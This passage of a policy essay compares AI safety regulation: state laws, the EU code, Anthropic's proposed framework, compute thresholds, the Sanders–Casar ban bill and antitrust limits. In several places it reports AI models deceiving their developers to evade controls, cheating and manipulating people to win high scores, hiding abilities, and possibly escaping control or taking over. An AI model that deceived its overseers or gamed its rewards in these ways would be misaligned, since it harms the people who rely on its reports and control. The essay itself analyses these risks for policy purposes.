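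Private auditors in Illinois mostly check whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. The tech industry coalition TechNet complained that they would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That objection would be stronger if auditors had to rate how dangerous a model was, which is harder to judge than compliance. But a company could pass the audit with a framework too weak to contain a dangerous model.

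The Accord leaves still more to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Under the Accord's text, the commitments could become law only "over time", but Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles.

### Two developers under the same rules

Consider two invented companies that sell their models in Europe and in all three states. Alder has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $200 million a year. Birch has trained one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $2 billion.

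Alder has no duties under the state laws, because training its model took less than a third of the compute at which those duties begin. That compute is three times the European threshold, so Alder has to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents unless it can show that the model is an exception. Three percent of Alder's annual revenue is only $6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million instead, which is more than 7% of that revenue.

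Birch is above every threshold in the table. Europe could fine it up to 3% of revenue, or $60 million. New York could fine it $1 million for a first violation, or 0.05% of revenue. A company that size would probably care more about the publicity than the fine. The Accord applies to Birch only if it signs.

If Birch learns on March 1 that it has lost control of a model and that somebody has been seriously hurt, it must tell New York and Illinois by March 4 and California by March 16. The Code of Practice also allows 15 days for serious harm to a person's health.

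The rules differ more if thieves copy Birch's model and nobody gets hurt. The Code gives Birch five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In New York and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights (its parameters) counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. Birch might therefore have to report the theft to Brussels but not to New York, although the thieves could use the model anywhere.

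The July break-in at Hugging Face would have been a difficult case too. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Under New York's definition, it would have counted only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and this had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since supported a wider duty. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a company should have to notify any organisation whose security its models breach during development or testing.

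If Alder trains its next model with four times the compute, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it becomes a frontier developer in all three states but not a large one, so it has to report incidents but does not need a safety framework. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, the additional duties start in 2028, because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could stay in the lighter tier however capable its models become.

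### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should cover large AI developers, whatever the properties of any particular model. They accept that the law often has to use proxies, but object that training compute is becoming a worse one.

In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and better still when given more time to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A threshold based on training compute misses abilities that come from thinking time or more efficient training.

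A model's total training compute is also getting harder to define. When legislators first adopted compute thresholds, pre-training took about 99% of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that later stages had grown to between 10% and 20%. Regulators have to decide whether to count the compute used for generating data, for failed runs that a developer restarts, and for learning that continues after release. If one model discovers a much better design for the next, they must also decide whether the second should have the same regulatory status as the first.

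These choices can determine whether a law applies. A developer might use 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 for generating training data. New York's definition includes the original run and later modifications to the model but does not mention generated data, so the total would be 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If New York counted generated data, as the EU does, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the law would apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to design training runs around such details and regulators to spend time investigating them, with no gain in safety.

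They would instead base coverage on something like a company's annual spending on AI research or on compute. By their count, five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Once a law covered a firm, regulators could examine its conduct as a whole, including how it guards its research secrets and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Regulators could not learn those things from the properties of a finished model. Financial and insurance regulators already supervise companies this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly. A company-wide approach could also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

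Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation for now may be to learn about the risks. So it matters less whether the trigger identifies dangerous models exactly, as long as it covers the companies where the danger will probably appear first.

But spending is also a proxy. A company could spend billions on AI for advertising and never build a dangerous model, while a small laboratory with a cheap training method could build one and stay below the law's spending threshold. Regulators would also need accounting rules to decide what counts as AI research, and companies have long experience classifying research expenses to their advantage, usually for taxes. However, a company's spending probably changes less from month to month than its research methods do, so legislators would not need to revise the definition as often.

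### Compute as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds, but only as a way to decide which models need testing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks. The article proposes using both. Every developer above a compute threshold would have to test its model for dangerous abilities, and the government would restrict the model only if the tests found some.

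The first stage saves a great deal of testing by filtering out models below a threshold. If developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them are above the threshold, and proper testing costs $500,000 per model, then testing only those ten costs $5 million instead of $500 million. The filter would miss a dangerous model below the threshold, but testing the other 990 models to find it would cost another $495 million, most of it paid by small companies. According to Transformer, universal testing would put many startups out of business and leave the market to the largest firms.

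Regulators can apply some other filters, such as a model's number of users or its observed effects, only after release, when the harm may already have happened.

Transformer concedes that reasoning models like o1 weaken the link between training compute and ability. It suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model, or adding a clause that covers any model as capable as those above the threshold. Transformer calls the clause a bit of a fudge. The clause also requires some testing of models below the threshold to find out which ones it covers.

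Mistakes have less serious consequences under this two-stage system than under a cap, which answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism. But the system does not help with dangerous models that are never tested, and those will become more common if training keeps getting more efficient. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would require more testing.

Anthropic (2026) combined a compute filter with a company test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative proposal from June. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Birch would qualify immediately, while Alder would qualify only through its research spending.

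A rough estimate suggests that Alder would fall below the spending test's $1 billion threshold. At 40% utilization, 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million H100 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $42 million. Even if the final run accounts for only a tenth of Alder's research compute, the total is about $420 million, so Alder would need to spend another $580 million on salaries and other research costs to reach $1 billion. The spending test is meant for companies that have raised a lot of money but do not yet sell much.

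Since a developer has to meet both conditions, an efficient lab with little money would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and says it may make sense to add a capability threshold. It wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

### Duties that follow measured danger

Once a developer is covered by one of these regimes, its duties can depend on what its models can do. Most companies' safety frameworks already work this way. They consist largely of if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. A company might promise stronger protection against model theft once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and much stronger protection once it can help an expert design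 a new one.

Twelve companies published such frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. They wanted to know what the frameworks commit companies to do, because legislators increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account. New York, for instance, can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. But the state does not set the capability levels or specify which safeguards each level requires, so a company that promises more than its rivals takes on more legal risk than they do.

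Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law separate from its own safety policy. He concludes that even a company that takes the exercise seriously may submit one document to satisfy the law and use another in practice. He has found the voluntary risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI very informative, often because they contain things that embarrass the companies, but he does not know how to specify a mandatory report that an unwilling company could not game.

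The federal government has tried a trigger based on capability alone. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a level above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. This system can identify a dangerous model however little compute it took, but participation is voluntary, so it only works if the developer submits the model for testing.

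Anthropic's framework would require developers to test their models for four risks and publish a summary of the results. The risks are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least every six months, developers would also have to publish a risk report on the models they sell and on any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The report would describe how each kind of harm might happen, what safeguards were in place, and how much risk remained.

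Under the framework, a reader of the public report should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who knows everything the developer knows. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models would publish a review that states any disagreement with the developer's main claims. To keep developers from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

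The proposal is weaker than New York's law on deadlines, since it would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident instead of three. But it is stronger on theft of a model's weights, which would count as an incident even if nobody had been hurt. Birch would therefore have to report the theft that it doesn't have to report under New York or Illinois law.

### Power to stop a model

None of the three state laws gives officials a general power to block a model because it is too dangerous. Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they pass safety tests, and proposes letting the government block or reverse a release. Anthropic's framework offers legislators several ways to do this.

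In one version, an agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access, or if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, forbid further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

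Anthropic also lists protections against abuse of this power. The agency might have to go to court before imposing a penalty, and it might be barred from acting on its own estimate of the risk. The second restriction would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it would also give the evaluator's opinion great weight. If the evaluator and the company both underestimated a danger, the agency could not intervene even if its own experts saw it.

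Amodei's June proposal concerned the release of models, while his November principles, as Mynavi News summarises them, also cover training and internal use. A developer would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when training starts, before internal use, and before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents its models caused. A government agency, or private testers licensed by the government, would test models and audit companies. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could stop training, internal use or release under a clearly defined procedure.

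The principle that an agency should block models whose safety lags behind their capability applies to both training and deployment. The agency could let one model go ahead because its developer had strong protection against theft and misuse, while making an equally capable model without that protection wait. A company could not satisfy this rule by using less compute, and it would have a reason to invest in safeguards before it needed them.

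Amodei's list also includes embedded evaluators and the waiting period between generations of models. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts whether the tests would constrain companies. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

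Leaders of other companies have moved in the same direction. Lehane wrote that OpenAI wants mandatory national rules that impose duties in proportion to capabilities and risks, with none for startups far from the frontier. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, similar to the one that supervises American stockbrokers. It would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Amodei, by contrast, wants an agency with the power to block releases from the first day.

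Critics mentioned in the same article worry that such rules will protect the companies asking for them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Exempting small developers reduces that advantage but does not remove it. A company like Alder would face the heaviest duties just as it became a serious competitor, and the evaluators judging its models might have trained at the laboratories it was trying to overtake.

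## The case for a ban, and the case for no limits

Caps, shared limits, risk budgets and audits all let companies keep building more capable models if they meet certain conditions. Some legislators and researchers want to ban the most capable systems because they doubt that any conditions would make those systems safe. Others want no limits because they fear regulators and the companies that help write the rules more than they fear the models.

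### What the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a permanent ban on systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and on systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold that covered systems matching people across a broad range of tasks.

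The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The invented company Alder, whose model is above that size, could sell it in Europe after testing it, but could not develop another like it in the United States. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so an administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Afterwards, developers would need a charter. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

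The broadest part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. People who broke the law, even recklessly, could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

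Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors' own press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, largely supports this objection, since it says that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI. That may be true, but the bill would reach much further than its title suggests. A ban would also still require measuring capability. Someone would have to test whether a model can deceive people, and a model that can might hide that ability.

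The bill has not become law, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations that week that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Casar has more support outside Congress. In an interview in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he cited a poll by a progressive think tank in which about 70% of Americans favoured an immediate ban and 25% opposed it. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concerns, asked for a more measured approach.

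Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, announced plans in September for at least a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. A narrow bill would still have to define the term, which the Sanders–Casar bill uses once and, according to Reason, never defines.

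### Why a rising limit may only postpone the danger

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He took Amodei's first essay on pacing as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, when in his view the only safe thing to do was stop. After the second essay, he corrected the figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

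Häggström changed his mind because of Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research on the next one. Suppose six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop the AI. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even assuming no progress during the waits. The legal wait that Amodei proposes, 60 to 90 days, would add 12 to 18 months, which is no longer trivial. But Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until the law binds his competitors too. Häggström finds this indefensible because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do.

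The sum treats a wait as pure delay. If each of those six generations has a 10% chance of escaping human control, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^6 ≈ 47%

The formula does not include the length of the waits, so by that formula a rising limit only changes when the danger comes. But if researchers use the waits to halve the chance for each generation, the total falls to about 26%. The argument for a ban therefore depends on how much safer people can make the models in the time they gain, and on whether they would know if they had failed.

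Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, is pessimistic about today's methods. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises lectures in which he says that training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks that nobody can yet rely on any of the available fixes, and that building AI as fast as possible would carry a risk of AI takeover close to 50%.

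He nevertheless recommends slowing down now, so that companies and governments can develop ways to slow down more sharply later. This recommendation seems to follow more directly from his evidence than a permanent ban does. Bad methods are a reason to wait for better ones, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would remain in force even if researchers found them.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, go further in criticizing gradual rules. They expect case-by-case approval to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

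### Amodei's answer

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, which bears directly on Häggström's argument. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

This promise is useful only if the company would learn the truth in time, and a company that can't see the danger ahead will learn of it too late. Amodei is right that one company's halt would not stop the others. Casar replied to the essay on the day it appeared: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The Sanders–Casar bill would stop every American competitor at once, so the remaining objection is mainly about China.

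Häggström wants the companies to stop even without a law. He supports a position called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness (SURA), which the writer Scott Alexander has argued against. Raising awareness matters because the case for stopping alone depends on whether such a sacrifice would persuade governments or competitors to follow, and nobody has tried it.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called some aspects of the bill "defensible" but said a permanent, unilateral ban was too broad, as quoted in RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026).

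### Who gains when the leaders slow down

The simplest case against limits is that companies already have enough reason to be careful. Trump said in September that technology executives would be "policing each other", since they could lose their companies if there were an accident. House Speaker Mike Johnson also prefers voluntary safeguards. Self-interest does restrain companies, but only up to a point, because a company can lose at most what it owns, while a catastrophe could do far greater harm to everyone else.

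The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* treats the rules with more suspicion because the leading companies are asking for them. It compares their proposals with two older schemes. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations of firms with at least 50 employees, which would keep prices high. American railways lobbied for published freight rates, which let each railway see whether another was secretly offering discounts. Similarly, Amodei wants AI companies to open their books so that others can verify their safety commitments.

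A safety agreement does resemble a price cartel. The table for the earlier game between companies A and B describes a cartel if "is cautious" becomes "charges high prices" and "races" becomes "undercuts its rival". Inspection helps sustain either agreement. But customers pay more under a price cartel and get nothing in return, whereas a safety agreement delays better products but may prevent a disaster. Anyone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will therefore see a safety agreement as just a cartel.

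The American Conservative also suggests that AI companies have a financial motive for a joint slowdown, since it would let them all cut their enormous spending on training without fear of being overtaken. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. The article also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Family ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong, but a contract as large as Accenture's gives any evaluator a reason to please its client.

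Whether limits entrench the leaders depends on the kind of limit. A capability limit stops the leader first and lets everyone behind it catch up, so a cartel of leaders would probably not want one. Expensive licences, or shares based on past size, would protect incumbents much better. Strict rules could also drive out open models, which anyone can download and run. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used the open model GLM to analyse the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked their use for this. Relying on a few closed suppliers carries that risk, although better safeguards would also reduce it.

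Anthropic's lobbying fits a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the regulation it wants, better than it fits the cartel charge. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the bill would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. A company trying to avoid oversight might support that bill, but one trying to crush small rivals with heavy regulation probably wouldn't. Amodei says advocating for his new principles will be one of his top priorities, and Bullock proposes to test this by writing the strong bill Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to support it.

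### Power over the world's computers

Rules that work as intended could still give too much power to whoever enforces them. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that the department Sanders and Casar propose could become politicised. The president could dismiss the cabinet secretary who decides which advanced systems may proceed. The column also cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak as evidence of federal incompetence, but concedes that they prove nothing about AI.

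The concern is greater for broader rules. Opponents of worldwide compute controls argue that these controls could help make an authoritarian government permanent. Monitoring AI chips would also intrude on users more than monitoring uranium does, though supporters often compare the two. Uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the reactors without watching the people who use the electricity. Chips can run almost any kind of computation, and nobody has found a technical way to detect only the dangerous ones while preserving other users' privacy, so strict controls would require intrusive monitoring of ordinary work.

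Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without controls and 5% with them. If the controls create a separate 10% chance of permanent tyranny, the chance that at least one of the two happens is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

On these numbers, the controls are still worth having unless the chance of tyranny exceeds about 16%. The threshold is lower for someone who considers permanent tyranny worse than extinction because of the suffering it could involve.

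The danger also depends on the design. Watching a few data centers with 100,000 chips each intrudes on far fewer people than registering every cluster of more than 16 chips, as the draft treaty would. Dividing authority between rival states, as that draft does, makes abuse by one government harder. The worst arrangement would be for a government to restrict everyone's computing except its own.

Leaving the companies alone could concentrate power as well. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who writes that even if companies learn to control superintelligence, it will obey "a tiny handful of people". Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, note that companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress accelerates, the same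 delay would give a company a much larger advantage over everyone else. Critics of compute control therefore need some other way to prevent power from concentrating in private companies.

### What delay would cost

Slower AI development could mean later cures for diseases and less help from robots. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, adds that surrendering America's lead would do serious harm to its economy and security. If AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, a one-year delay would lose about 2% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by roughly two percentage points. That is a small reduction, but the harm from a delay would fall unevenly. Someone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured in the lost year would also miss the benefits of the other 49. A permanent ban would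 have to reduce the risk by much more to be justified, because it gives up the benefits of superintelligence in every year.

The danger may also never arrive. Shortages of computing power or data, or diminishing returns to research, could keep AI progress at its present speed even after AI does much of the research. Fist and Khan observed that a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast, which weakened this objection.

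Fist and Khan think a targeted slowdown might sacrifice little, because the chips and staff it freed could help spread existing AI through other fields. This is plausible, but there would still be a real loss, since companies presumably put those resources into AI research because they expected the highest return there. They worry more about what politicians will do in a crisis without a prepared plan. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centers, which would also block computing power that could serve the rest of the economy.

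### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies compete partly by improving their products, so an agreement to hold back a better product can break the law, just as an agreement to keep prices high can. European law is similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

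AI companies would answer that their agreement protects the public. A professional society of American engineers used that defence in the 1970s for its ban on competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 and told the society to take it to Congress.

A friendly administration's approval is not enough to protect companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise prices by showing that federal officials knew of it and tacitly approved, because Congress had specified how to obtain an exemption. By the same reasoning, signing the White House accord would probably not protect companies that later agreed on a capability limit.

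By November 2026 the subject had reached the legal press. In Law360, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) say a new phase of the AI debate began with Amodei's September essay, which called on the industry to slow capability development deliberately. Case law leaves companies some safer options. Each may slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they may jointly ask Congress for a law. Agreeing on how to measure perplexity is also less risky than agreeing on a score at which to stop.

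Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. The American Conservative sees this as permission to form a cartel. A waiver would need limits, because executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or release dates. A statute that limited AI development directly would remove most of the legal problem, since companies do not need to agree with each other to obey a law. It would also bind companies that had refused to join an agreement.

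## Which measure keeps track of danger

Companies will arrange their work around whatever quantity is limited once the limit constrains them. A good measure therefore has to rise as models become more dangerous, mean the same thing at every company, and keep doing both after it becomes a target. The last requirement is hard to meet because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Nobody can observe danger directly, so most of the evidence concerns capability. Capability is an imperfect substitute, since a strong model with good safeguards can be safer than a weaker one without them.

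### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, which people in the field call algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a little less than a threefold reduction each year. At exactly threefold, the time it takes for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today to need only 10^24 is

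ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

On the middle estimate, a model that now needs a hundred times the compute that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty permits would fit under the treaty's ceiling in about 4.2 years. At the two ends of the range, it would take 2.8 or 7.8 years. After another 4.2 years on the middle estimate, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could train the model in under three weeks, though an eight-year extrapolation is not very reliable.

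On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms. He thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow.

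The disclosure matters for the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all apply from 10^26 FLOP. It also worried supporters of international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes later training as well as pre-training. Some plans would let companies publish better algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon become dangerous.

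Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and so may Opus 5.5. If Nesov is right, the best models are still among those that use the most compute, and a threshold of 10^26 covers them but misses capable models just behind them.

### Operations that a total misses

A single total also counts every operation as equally useful, when operations now differ widely in how much they improve a model. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. If OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pre-training,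 the scores would barely have changed. However, some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training remains as productive at larger scales, a model could stay well below a compute threshold and still exceed the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch.

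Distillation causes a different accounting problem. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student learns much faster than it would from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If that ratio held at the frontier, the student of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. Whether the law covers the student would then depend on whether regulators count the teacher's compute too. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may be quite different for frontier models, but companies now distil many of the models they sell.

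Training compute doesn't include compute spent after release. A user can let a model reason for longer, or give it a web browser or a program for writing and running code, and o3 did much better with such tools. Two customers with the same model may therefore be able to do very different amounts of harm, even though the training compute is the same. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs are the path to capability, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

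### Can regulators lower the threshold?

One way to account for algorithmic progress is to lower the compute threshold. To offset a threefold annual gain, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Anthropic's proposal in June to start at 10^25 would offset about 2.1 years of progress. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That is some evidence that lowering the threshold applies it to the right developers.

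A fixed schedule of cuts would depend on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which nobody knows precisely. Suppose the law lowers a threshold threefold a year while the compute needed halves every five months, or falls 5.3-fold a year. After three years, a model at the threshold would be as capable as one that took more than five times the original threshold's compute when the schedule began. Legislators would also have to keep lowering the threshold for as long as progress continued, and each cut would bring more models under it, most of them harmless. This would become a problem sooner for a cap than for a reporting threshold.

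The other answer is that compute only has to serve as a first filter. Epoch AI, which lists most of the weaknesses above, still thinks it can, partly because the unit is the same at every company and frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing among the models that use the most compute. That does not make compute a good measure of how dangerous one model is compared with another.

A cap on a company's total research compute would avoid some of these problems, because moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning would not reduce the total. But someone would have to decide what counts as research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies rename their projects to escape it. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability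 research, and they ignore anything that uses little compute. Counting everything a company does would be the most robust definition, but it would leave no way to set aside compute for safety work. They suggest dropping some of their exemptions for safety and product work if these prove too hard to judge.

### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss

Pachocki proposes to limit log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error. It falls when a developer finds a better pre-training algorithm, so it detects progress that a count of operations misses. It misses most other progress, which is why OpenAI's log-perplexity curve was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The curve began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may partly be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes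 that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of text for the test.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 with his company's loss curve and some awkward figures about OpenAI's. Kaplan compared each model's pre-training loss (another name for log-perplexity) with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table gives the figures from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

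| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either and scores 12 points below o3. A limit on text prediction set at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

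A safety limit needs an upper bound on capability, and Kaplan concludes that loss gives only a lower bound. A model that predicts text very well is at least fairly capable, but one that predicts it less well may be much more capable than you would expect from its loss.

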